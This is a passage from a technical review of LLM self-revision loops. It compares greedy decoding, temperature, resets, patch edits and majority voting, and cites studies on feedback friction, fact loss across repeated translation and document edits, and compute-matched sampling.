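The reset stopped many drafts from repeating, but most of them still failed. Llama's successes rose from 9 to 18 out of 83, and GLM's from 4 to 10 out of 120. Even Llama's gain is uncertain, because an exact test gives a p-value of 0.064, although the bootstrap confidence interval on the same pairs excludes zero.

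A small follow-up with GLM suggests that the earlier dialogue was causing the model to repeat its drafts. On 60 stuck drafts from the lexical and compositional tasks, the next draft was new 10 percent of the time with the full history, 25 percent with the last two drafts and reports, 52 percent with only the last draft and report, and 67 percent after a full reset. The old drafts may act as examples for the model to copy. Final success rose only from 0 to 5 percent, or three of the 60 drafts.

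Results from three other models were mixed. On 868 stuck drafts from lexical and compositional tasks, the reset changed the escape rate by −60.6 to +36.0 points, depending on the model and task. The final success rate changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of the nine model-task combinations and rose by 27.3 points in the ninth, which had only 11 drafts.

The negative results are partly due to a problem specific to greedy decoding. If the first revision returns the first draft unchanged, deleting the history recreates the prompt that just failed. The reset recreated the failed prompt in 209 cases, and in 199 of them the model wrote the same text again. Excluding these cases changed the reset's effect on Qwen3 14B's escapes in one task from −31.7 to +13.0 points. Sampling has its clearest advantage here because it can produce a different revision from an identical prompt.

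### What this means for temperature

A different draft is not necessarily a better one. Llama gained roughly one success for every four extra escapes from a failed draft, and GLM one for every ten, and the escapes may not have caused those successes.

Raising the temperature would probably help even less than a reset. After a reset, the models' edits more often moved the length towards the target, whereas a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely whether or not they help. It can also make the model drop a required phrase from a draft that needed only a small cut. This argument is based on how the two methods work, because no experiment in the study compares them.

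Sampling gives the loop another chance to succeed in every round. The verifier stops the loop as soon as a draft passes, so later revisions can't spoil a correct draft, as they can when the model judges its own answers. If each sampled revision independently has a 2 percent chance of passing, there is a 15 percent chance that at least one of eight will pass, while a greedy loop stuck at a fixed point has no chance. Most of the extra drafts will still fail, so whether sampling is worthwhile depends on how much compute each round takes. It also depends on how well sampling works compared with a fresh start, which discards both the failed draft and the history.

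More greedy rounds helped mainly where the model was still making progress. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed trajectories, 24 from each of six local models, to as many as 32 revisions. Only 12 passed, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that rarely repeated itself. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B had one pass each, and the other three models had none. Another 19 trajectories, 18 of them Gemma's, ran out of room in the prompt before reaching 32 revisions.

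### Models that resist correct feedback

The same difficulty appears in question answering. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. This model could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The loop stopped at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall with further attempts.

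Every model tested levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The loops ran at temperature 0, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which ran at temperature 1 and also levelled off. Because its extended thinking also set it apart, that sampled loop can't be fairly compared with the ones at temperature 0.

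In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the chance that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. The right answer is 1/2, but the model answered 1/4 after assuming that the region is a smaller rectangle. The feedback explained that the region's boundaries are slanted lines. When asked whether its understanding had changed, the model said yes and restated the correction accurately, but then answered 1/4 again.

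Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors that remained for the two Claude models and found that 63 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the task, came from failing to use good feedback. Most of the rest came from poor feedback. On multiple-choice questions, many models kept returning to the same one or two options instead of trying each in turn.

In one test of whether a higher temperature helps models move past a failed draft, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick made their first attempt at temperature 0, and the temperature rose by 0.15 with each new attempt, reaching 0.6 on the fifth. The answers became more varied, but accuracy was only slightly higher than in a loop kept at temperature 0. Most of the new answers were also wrong, because there are many possible wrong answers. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of temperature, but it tests only one gradual schedule,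 and the results appear in graphs without error bars.

A second method raised accuracy further on both multiple-choice and open questions, although accuracy still fell short of the target. At each attempt, the model generated 25 answers with the same rising temperature, and the program discarded every answer that had already failed. It then picked one of the remaining answers at random, or one of the 25 if none was new.

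Discarding old answers can help much more than sampling alone. Suppose that 90 percent of the time a model repeats an answer that has already failed, 8 percent of the time it gives a new wrong answer, and 2 percent of the time it gives the right answer. One ordinary sample has a 2 percent chance of being right. If the loop draws 25 samples and discards the old answers, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one new answer remains. One in five new answers is right, so keeping one of them raises the overall chance of success to about 19 percent, but each attempt requires 25 times as many outputs.

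Rejecting repeated drafts suits questions with short answers. On a four-option question, rejecting the three wrong answers leaves only the right one. A writing task has almost unlimited wrong drafts, and changing one word makes a failed draft count as new. For the exact-length tasks, a program would do better to reject drafts with the wrong word count than drafts it has seen before.

Confidence helps to predict which questions will resist correction. To measure it, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to a question at T = 0.7, with the previous answer and the feedback in the prompt, and grouped the outputs by final answer. If group i has probability Pᵢ, the semantic entropy is

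H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

The entropy of the 50 answers is 0 when they all agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two. The loop fixed almost none of the model's initial errors where the entropy was near zero, and between 40 and 80 percent of them where it was higher.

This is a correlation, but it suggests a practical limit on temperature. If 50 samples at T = 0.7 all give the same wrong answer, a few more at that setting are unlikely to give a different one. A much higher temperature might, but it would also disturb every other step of the reasoning.

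## How much of the original survives many rounds

A loop that keeps changing its draft avoids getting stuck, but each rewrite can lose something that was right in the first version. It might change a date, turn "often" into "always", or drop a qualification. If the model gets only the latest version in each round, it can't compare it with earlier ones, so lost details rarely come back and losses accumulate.

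If each fact in a text survives any one round with probability s, the expected share of facts left after n rounds is sⁿ.

| Survival per round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 54% | 5% |

Here s works like a keep rate for facts, and the fix rate is zero, so the ceiling is also zero. Putting the original text in every prompt could raise the fix rate and, with it, the ceiling. If each round restored 30 percent of the missing facts, the ceiling formula would give 91 percent of the facts present in the long run at s = 0.97.

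The formula sⁿ assumes that a fact's chance of surviving a round doesn't depend on earlier rounds. In real texts, fragile facts are probably lost first, so losses slow down, and they stop if the draft reaches a fixed point. Losses can also come in bursts, because dropping a paragraph removes every fact in it at once.

When facts are lost in bursts, the average share that survives can stay the same while individual documents differ widely. Suppose each round has a 5 percent chance of destroying a fifth of the remaining facts and otherwise destroys none. After 20 rounds, an average of 82 percent of the facts survive, and 36 percent of documents keep every fact. If each of 100 facts instead had an independent 1 percent chance of loss per round, the average would be the same, but almost no document would keep every fact.

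### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured how much of a text was lost over 100 rounds of translation. In each round, a model translated the English text into another language and back, and only the new English version went into the next round. They used 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news articles, each 100 to 200 words long. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did most of the translating.

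Factuality was measured with FActScore, which breaks a text into small separate claims and gives the share that a reference supports. The reference was the original text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. Because the score covers only claims still in the text, it can stay high even when facts have dropped out.

Llama repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. Each version reads like a plausible news item, but by round 10 a bus had received the fine, by round 50 the bus had received compensation instead, and by round 100 the compensation had gone to a small car.

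The table gives the average change per round in the factuality score, which runs from 0 to 1, for the news articles.

| Language in between | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

Both models lost facts roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely each language resembles English and how much text in that language the models were trained on.

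The rates are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't have held for all 100 rounds. At a loss of 0.038 per round, Mistral's score would reach zero by round 27. In a harder test, each round went through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each step. The score was 0.063 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all of the loss came in the first 10 rounds.

Rephrasing is closer to revision than translation is. When the models rephrased 30 of the news articles, factuality fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

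### Temperature in the translation loop

Mohamed and colleagues also varied the temperature alone. Llama translated 30 news articles through French at temperatures of 0.000001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At the lowest setting, which is close to greedy decoding, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The decline was greater at higher temperatures and steepest at 1, where the texts were still moving away from the originals at the end.

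The paper shows these results only as curves, without an exact figure for the size of the effect. It does print the opening of one article as it stood after 100 rounds at each temperature. The article is about a penalty that UEFA, European football's governing body, imposed on the English and Irish football associations.

| Temperature | Penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Fines | National anthems were booed |
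| 0.25 | Fines | National anthems were booed |
| 0.5 | Sanctions | National anthems were insulted |
| 0.75 | Sanctions | National anthems were deemed offensive |
| 1 | Sanctions | Incidents before the match |

At a temperature of 0.75, the anthems get the blame in the text instead of the crowd. At a temperature of 1, the text is vague enough to be true but no longer includes the story.

A fixed point or a short cycle would produce the level curve near zero, and Geng and colleagues found that greedy rewriting loops usually reach one within a few rounds. If that happened here, the low temperature preserved the text from round two, including any errors. Mohamed and colleagues tested temperature only with French, which is the easiest case because the model's most likely translation is usually faithful. With Thai, the most likely translation may be wrong more often, and a low temperature would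 then repeat the mistake.

The stricter the prompt, the better the texts also kept their facts and wording. The experiment, again with Llama and 30 news articles, compared three prompts: a bare request to translate, the paper's standard prompt, which asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and a stricter one that told it not to "add, omit, or modify any details". The results are again only in graphs.

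All the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may lose much less. Translation also differs from critique in that a translator has to replace every word in every round, whereas a model revising its own draft can leave most of it alone. But a model responding to a critique is supposed to change the substance of the text, which a translator has to preserve.

### Twenty edits to a working document

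Much larger models also damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields. Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it, so the method needs no answer key. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

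Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The model handled every edit in a new session, so it saw the current files but none of the earlier versions. For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that compares the content of the returned document with the original and ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g.

The three best models lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50 percent. The constant-rate column in the table shows what the total loss would be if the loss from the first round trip were repeated ten times. The last column shows the share of runs that lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

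| Model | Score after 2 edits | Constant-rate prediction for 20 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 71.5% |

Every model in the table did better than a constant rate predicts. This may be partly because most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the tests repeated some. Repeating an edit does less damage than making a different one. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 when it made and reversed the same edit ten times, but 66.9 when the edits varied.

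For the three best models, large failures caused 81 to 86 percent of the total loss, while many other round trips returned the document almost intact. A short trial can therefore be misleading. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it. For the two Claude models, missing items accounted for only 22 to 27 percent of the loss. Altered content is harder to spot because the document doesn't get shorter.

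This experiment can't show how much of the damage comes from sampling, because Laban and colleagues do not report a temperature or any repeat runs of the main test. In a separate set of longer tests, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 edits and 58.7 after 100. The 20-edit score is close to the 71.5 in the main test, so the average seems fairly stable, but the same document could still fail at a different point in each run.

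Factors other than sampling clearly matter. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing. Sampling may still decide which runs suffer a large failure. Running the same edits on one document many times would help to settle this, because chance would be an unlikely cause if the same edit failed every time.

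There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the paper appeared in April 2026. Newer models may well score higher, since scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months.

### Open answers and fixed choices

Small changes can build up only if the output has room for them. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models the same questions in free-form and multiple-choice formats. The models reviewed their answers for five rounds, with the earlier answers still in the prompt. One set of questions asked what a pronoun refers to, and the other covered common misconceptions.

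Rahmani and colleagues report that free-form answers switched between right and wrong much more often than answers chosen from fixed options. Many of the early changes to free-form answers were corrections, but in later rounds the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When models chose from fixed options, their wrong choices tended to persist. Asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama-3.1-8B first picked a wrong option, then switched to another wrong one and kept it for three more rounds. It didn't choose the right option, that there is no such church, until the fifth round.

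Their accuracy figures show a weaker pattern. The table averages the six models' results with the plainest of the three prompting methods.

| Questions and format | First answer | After round 2 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free-form | 21.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns, fixed choice | 36.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Misconceptions, free-form | 73.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions, fixed choice | 57.5% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

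Scores on the free-form answers finished about where they started, and scores on the fixed choices rose 2 to 4 points. With only about 100 questions in each set, a rise and fall of 2 points could easily be noise. Some of the free-form changes may also come from the marking, since a model judged those answers and could mark two wordings of the same answer differently. Individual models sometimes lost a lot, as when Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81.1 to 68.4 percent on the free-form misconception questions.

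The study compares answer formats and does not report a temperature, so it provides no direct evidence about randomness. It does show that restricting the output to prevent drift preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Changing less of the text

A loop can also preserve more of a draft by rewriting less of it each round. Suppose a full rewrite keeps each fact with a probability of 0.97, and an edit to one tenth of the text keeps each fact in that tenth with the same probability. The average survival rate is then 0.997 per round, and 94 percent of the facts survive 20 rounds, compared with 54 percent under full rewrites. This works at any temperature, because the model doesn't regenerate the rest of the text in that round.

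Models often change far more than the task requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. One program needed only a one-line change to pass the tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks and data conversions that no test required.

The measure of over-editing was the normalised edit distance, in tokens, between the buggy program and the model's repair, minus the distance for the smallest repair. Only repairs that passed the tests were included. Over-editing averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and setting. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt cut the average to 0.131 and raised the share of programs fixed by 2.3 percentage points. Over-editing fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning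 effort, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

Zhu and colleagues still found a gain in programs fixed when they sampled repeatedly at T = 1, so the gain was not due to one lucky sample. They did not compare temperatures, and each test involved only one repair. In a loop, unnecessary code from one round would become part of the next draft.

Training can also make edits smaller. A small Qwen model rewarded only for working repairs had an average excess of 0.189. When the reward also penalised large edits, the excess fell to 0.050 and the model fixed slightly more programs.

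A stricter method is to have the model return a patch, which specifies the lines to replace and their new text. A program makes the replacement, so every other line stays unchanged. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) applies this method to scientific papers. Each patch covers at most 40 consecutive lines. The program accepts a patch only if the paper still compiles and all its citations and numbers appear in an approved record. Otherwise, it restores the previous version.

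Yang's main comparison is weaker than it looks. An unrelated statement about "12 layers" survived all 192 patches and none of the 192 full rewrites, but a script made the rewrites and changed that number every time. The test shows that the checks work as designed, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would damage unrelated text this way.

In a live test with the model qwen3.7-plus, the program accepted 75 percent of the patches. The rest failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. Among the accepted patches, 94 percent fixed the fault and 94 percent left the unrelated statement intact, so a patch can still change the wrong line. When a patch fails, the system rewrites the whole section, which again risks changing unrelated text. Yang developed the method for a commercial writing product, and no independent comparison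 with real full rewrites is available.

Direct comparisons of local edits and full rewrites give mixed results. *MemMend* (2026) reports that local edits to answers about long conversations matched the reference answers better than full rewrites. On a second set of 451 questions, local edits scored only 0.44 points higher, which could be chance. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) describes a system that blanks out and refills only the doubtful passages in a summary. When new information required broad changes, full rewrites were more faithful to the source.

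Giving a model editing tools doesn't ensure small edits. On DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 had tools for reading, writing and running code. It could have changed single passages by running code, but it wrote out whole files in about half of its edits. It scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them.

### Checking what has to stay

Small edits are also easier to check. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether model judges detected a change in meaning, such as "often" becoming "always". Each judge evaluated the change once on its own and once within a broader rewrite of the passage. The judges wrongly approved it more often in the rewrite, by 23 percentage points for GLM and 60 for DeepSeek, with Qwen and Gemma in between. In one case, DeepSeek detected the change but described it as minor and approved the rewrite.

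A critique step could miss drift in the same way if it reviews a full rewrite. Giving the judges a checklist reduced wrong approvals on the same rewrites by 24 to 76 points. Three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80.

A program can more reliably check that numbers, names and citations survive revision by comparing each new draft with a list taken from the original. Comparing each draft only with the previous one would let small changes accumulate. Qualifiers such as "often" are harder to check this way because a good revision may express the same idea differently, so checking them still requires a model or a person.

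## Revising a draft or sampling a new one

When a draft may be wrong, a loop can revise it or resample, which means generating a new draft from the task without showing the model the earlier one. A revision carries over the draft's good parts along with its errors. Resampling gives up those good parts, but the new draft's errors depend less on the earlier ones. Resampling also keeps the first answer, so a program can collect several answers and return the most common one by majority vote.

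### What independence adds to a vote

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers are the same. The vote is right if at least three answers are right, which has a probability of

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

Voting is 8 points more accurate than a single answer here, but shared errors reduce or remove that gain. In every row of the table, a single answer is right 60 percent of the time on average.

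| Where the five answers come from | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples, with a 0.6 chance of being right on every question | 68% |
| Fresh samples, with a 0.8 chance on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half | 63% |
| Fresh samples, always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest | 60% |
| Five revisions that all keep one draft's answer | 60% |

Fresh samples still share errors because the same model produces them all. On questions where each sample has a 0.4 chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 percent. If the wrong answers all differed from one another, two matching right answers would be enough to win, and the vote would be right 66 percent of the time.

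*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which most samples made the same error. A mathematics model had to name the curve (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. Of 61 fresh samples, 34 answered "circle", so the vote was wrong. When the same model revised each sample before voting, "ellipse" won by 13 votes to 5.

Voting needs some randomness, because repeatable greedy decoding would give the same answer to a prompt all five times. Raising the temperature can make the samples more varied but may also make each one less accurate. If a higher temperature lowered the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.56 on every question, a vote of five would score 61 percent, barely better than the 60 percent from one answer at the lower temperature.

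### The pull of a wrong draft

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong draft in the prompt harms the next answer. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems with no draft, then with one or two wrong drafts and an instruction to check each draft before writing a new solution. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each set, so a model often saw another model's mistake instead of its own.

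The experiment used only problems that these three models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, and 132 of the GPQA science questions, averaged over 16 samples per problem. The two proprietary models were tested only on mathematics.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, one wrong draft |
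|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 16.9% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics sets, while the strongest proprietary models lost little. Each open model ran at the same temperature with and without the draft (0.6 or 1.0, depending on the model), so the comparison isolates the effect of the draft. It does not show whether a different temperature would weaken that effect.

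The scores with a wrong draft are fix rates, so they can be compared with the accuracy of fresh answers. When GPT-OSS-20B's draft is known to be wrong, a fresh answer to a problem like these is nearly three times as likely to be right as a revision. The comparison is less one-sided when the draft may already be right, because revision can keep a right answer. With a starting accuracy of 58.6 percent and a fix rate of 20.5 percent, one round of revision would lower accuracy only if it made more than about 14 percent of the right answers wrong.

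When Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop in which each answer became the next draft, its accuracy gradually fell over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers steadily rose. The comparison favours voting, because the vote combines several answers and the loop's score is an average over 16 trajectories. It would have been fairer to take a vote over the 16 final revisions too, but the lack of that vote can't explain why the loop's own accuracy fell.

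Drawing more samples from the same prompt did not reliably remove the harm from a wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B found the right answer at least once in five attempts on 83 percent of the AIME 2024 problems when it had no draft, but on only 40 percent when it had one wrong draft. On AIME 2025, Nemotron-7B's figure fell only from 87.5 to 86.5 percent.

Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so they could count the edits between two solutions. Solutions written after a wrong draft were structurally closer to that draft than fresh solutions were. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the resemblance, and accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks.

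Attempts to remove the effect had mixed results. In one, the model planned a strategy from scratch and used it to filter the draft down to its useful steps. On the HMMT problems, this raised Nemotron-32B to 92.0 percent, above its score with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B reached only 45.8 percent. Filtering also takes at least twice as much computation. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error raised its score with a wrong draft from 17.5 to 40.6 percent on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8 to 20.7 percent on AIME 2025. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

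### Repeated sampling at equal token cost

A loop that critiques and revises uses several times as many tokens as one answer, so a fair test has to let repeated sampling use the same number. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei made this comparison for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For each question, Mirzaei drew 16 samples at T = 0.7 and used them to estimate the accuracy of a majority vote for any number of tokens up to the total for 16 samples. Mirzaei then compared each method with a majority vote that generated the same number of tokens.

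Self-Refine ran for three rounds with greedy decoding. The last column gives its difference from the vote in percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

| Model and benchmark | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
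| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single greedy answer, but used seven model calls instead of one. Either the loop changed very few answers, or it corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

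Reflexion, which retries an answer only when the model judges it wrong, scored 1.4 and 1.5 points below the vote with the 3B model, differences well within the noise. Mirzaei also tested a version that always retried three times, which scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below the vote across all six settings.

The study made 36 comparisons with voting, including some for methods that don't revise. No method was significantly better than voting. In ten comparisons, the method was significantly worse after correcting for the number of methods tested in the same setting, but only two of these differences remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. Those two were for forced retries with the 7B model on MATH-500 and for a method in which the 3B model picked the best of its own eight samples. Self-Refine did worse than voting in all six of its comparisons, but none of these differences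 was significant after the stricter correction.

A limit on answer length accounts for some of the gap on MATH-500. The program cut off each output at 1,024 tokens, and in some settings methods with a single final answer lost at least 10 percent of their answers as a result. A vote can lose a few samples and still return an answer. On the questions that every method answered, Self-Refine's deficit with the 7B model shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. However, Mirzaei's token count favors the loops because it includes only the text that models wrote. Counting the text they read would make the loops appear to use more compute, because the model rereads the earlier rounds in each new one.

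The loops ran at temperature 0 and the vote at 0.7, so temperature could explain the difference between their results. Mirzaei checked this by comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer. In five of the six settings, the difference was between −1.5 and +3.2 points and could easily be due to chance. In the sixth, greedy decoding was 5.7 points better, with a p-value of 0.031 before correction. A single answer at 0.7 was no better than a greedy one, so the vote's gain seems to come from having several different answers. Mirzaei never ran Self-Refine with sampling, so the check does not show how it would perform that way.

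### Refining every sample before the vote

*Refining Over Resampling* reaches the opposite conclusion with a method that combines sampling and revision. The model writes eight independent drafts. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites every draft, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers determines the output. The model samples at T = 0.7 in every step.

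The argument for revising a draft is that extra samples soon repeat the same ideas. When a program grouped samples by text similarity, two samples for an AIME 2024 problem fell into about 1.2 groups on average, and 32 samples into only about 2.5. The test used a single temperature, so it is unclear how much more varied the samples would have been at a higher one.

The table compares a vote over eight plain samples with a vote over eight refined ones. AMC is a mathematics competition, and OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

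| Model | AMC | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Compute, relative to the plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.0 → 67.5% | 39.5 → 47.2% | 79.0 → 81.6% | about 6 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.5 → 32.5% | 12.5 → 24.5% | 29.4 → 58.0% | about 34 times |
| Ministral-8B | 27.5 → 42.5% | 23.5 → 29.0% | 59.2 → 65.8% | about 21 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5 → 32.5% | 20.0 → 22.5% | 49.8 → 56.2% | about 23 times |

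The last column is a rough estimate from the paper's compute figures, assuming that eight samples take eight times as much compute as one greedy answer. The paper counts two arithmetic operations per model parameter for every token read or written. It also states that the main comparison matches the number of drafts, not the total compute. The refined method makes 104 model calls per question, compared with eight for the plain vote.

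The difference in budget probably explains most of the disagreement with Mirzaei, though the models and prompts also differ. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, starts from a vote that scored only 29.4 percent. In Mirzaei's study, a single sample from the instruction-tuned model of that size scored 44.1 percent. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to finish its solution and state an answer in the expected form. Accuracy still reached 55.6 percent without the critique, compared with 58.0 percent for the full method, which supports this explanation.

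### The same idea at equal compute

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* shares four authors with *Refining Over Resampling* and matches the total compute. Its method samples four drafts at T = 0.7 and revises each one with greedy decoding. When a draft reaches a fixed point, the program keeps that draft's answer as a vote and spends the remaining compute on a new sample.

Both papers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their results can be compared, although their prompts and rules for reading answers differ. Budgets are in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) per question.

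| Benchmark | Eight refined drafts, earlier paper | Plain vote, 200 TFLOPs | Plain vote, 800 TFLOPs | New method, 800 TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.2% | 46.4% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 12.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 18.0% |

On MATH-500, 200 TFLOPs is enough compute for about 25 plain samples. Voting over those samples did slightly better than refining eight drafts over four rounds, and it also did better on three of the other four benchmarks. With 800 TFLOPs, voting over plain samples matched or beat refinement on every benchmark except AMC, where it trailed by less than one question out of 40. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the two methods tie on three benchmarks and that voting wins on the other two.

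Most of the new method's own gain came from its extra samples. Revising the first four drafts added at most 2.5 points, while replacing finished drafts with new samples added 3 to 6. The main advantage of revising was speed. On one processor, the method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question on part of MATH-500, compared with 176.5 for the vote. But when the limit was on sequential steps instead of compute, the vote reached the same accuracy with less than half the compute.

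Whether revision was worthwhile depended on how many answers it fixed and how many it spoiled. Bilal and colleagues calculated a net repair rate by subtracting the spoiled answers from the fixed ones and dividing by the number of revisions. Their method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points where this rate was above 0.25 percent, and lost by an average of 8.7 points where it was negative. The rate correlated strongly with the difference between the methods (r = 0.76). On logic and spatial puzzles from the LiveBench benchmark, voting won with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

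With Gemma 4, revision scored 7.0 and 14.5 points higher in two settings, mainly because it fixed the format of the answers. Only 37 to 41 percent of the samples ended with the final answer in the required box, compared with 98 to 100 percent after revision. A better first prompt or a more flexible answer parser might have achieved the same gain without a loop.

The study also included a loop that sampled its revisions at T = 0.7. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 59.0 percent as the budget grew. This is weaker evidence for greedy revision than it looks, because the loop also used a different prompt, which gave the model the number of rounds completed and instructed it to continue the solution from a given step. The loop also never replaced a finished draft. At the largest budget, it corrected 218 wrong answers and made 278 correct ones wrong, a net loss of about 1 percent of its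 trajectories. That loss is far too small to explain a 20-point drop, so something else, such as revisions without a readable answer, probably caused much of it.

### Reasoning models and the price of another attempt

Many of these experiments used small models that do not reason at length before answering. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling with revision in newer reasoning models and priced every call at market rates. Two models ran the revision loop, and the stronger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, got these results on 60 hard mathematics problems.

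| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| One round of critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
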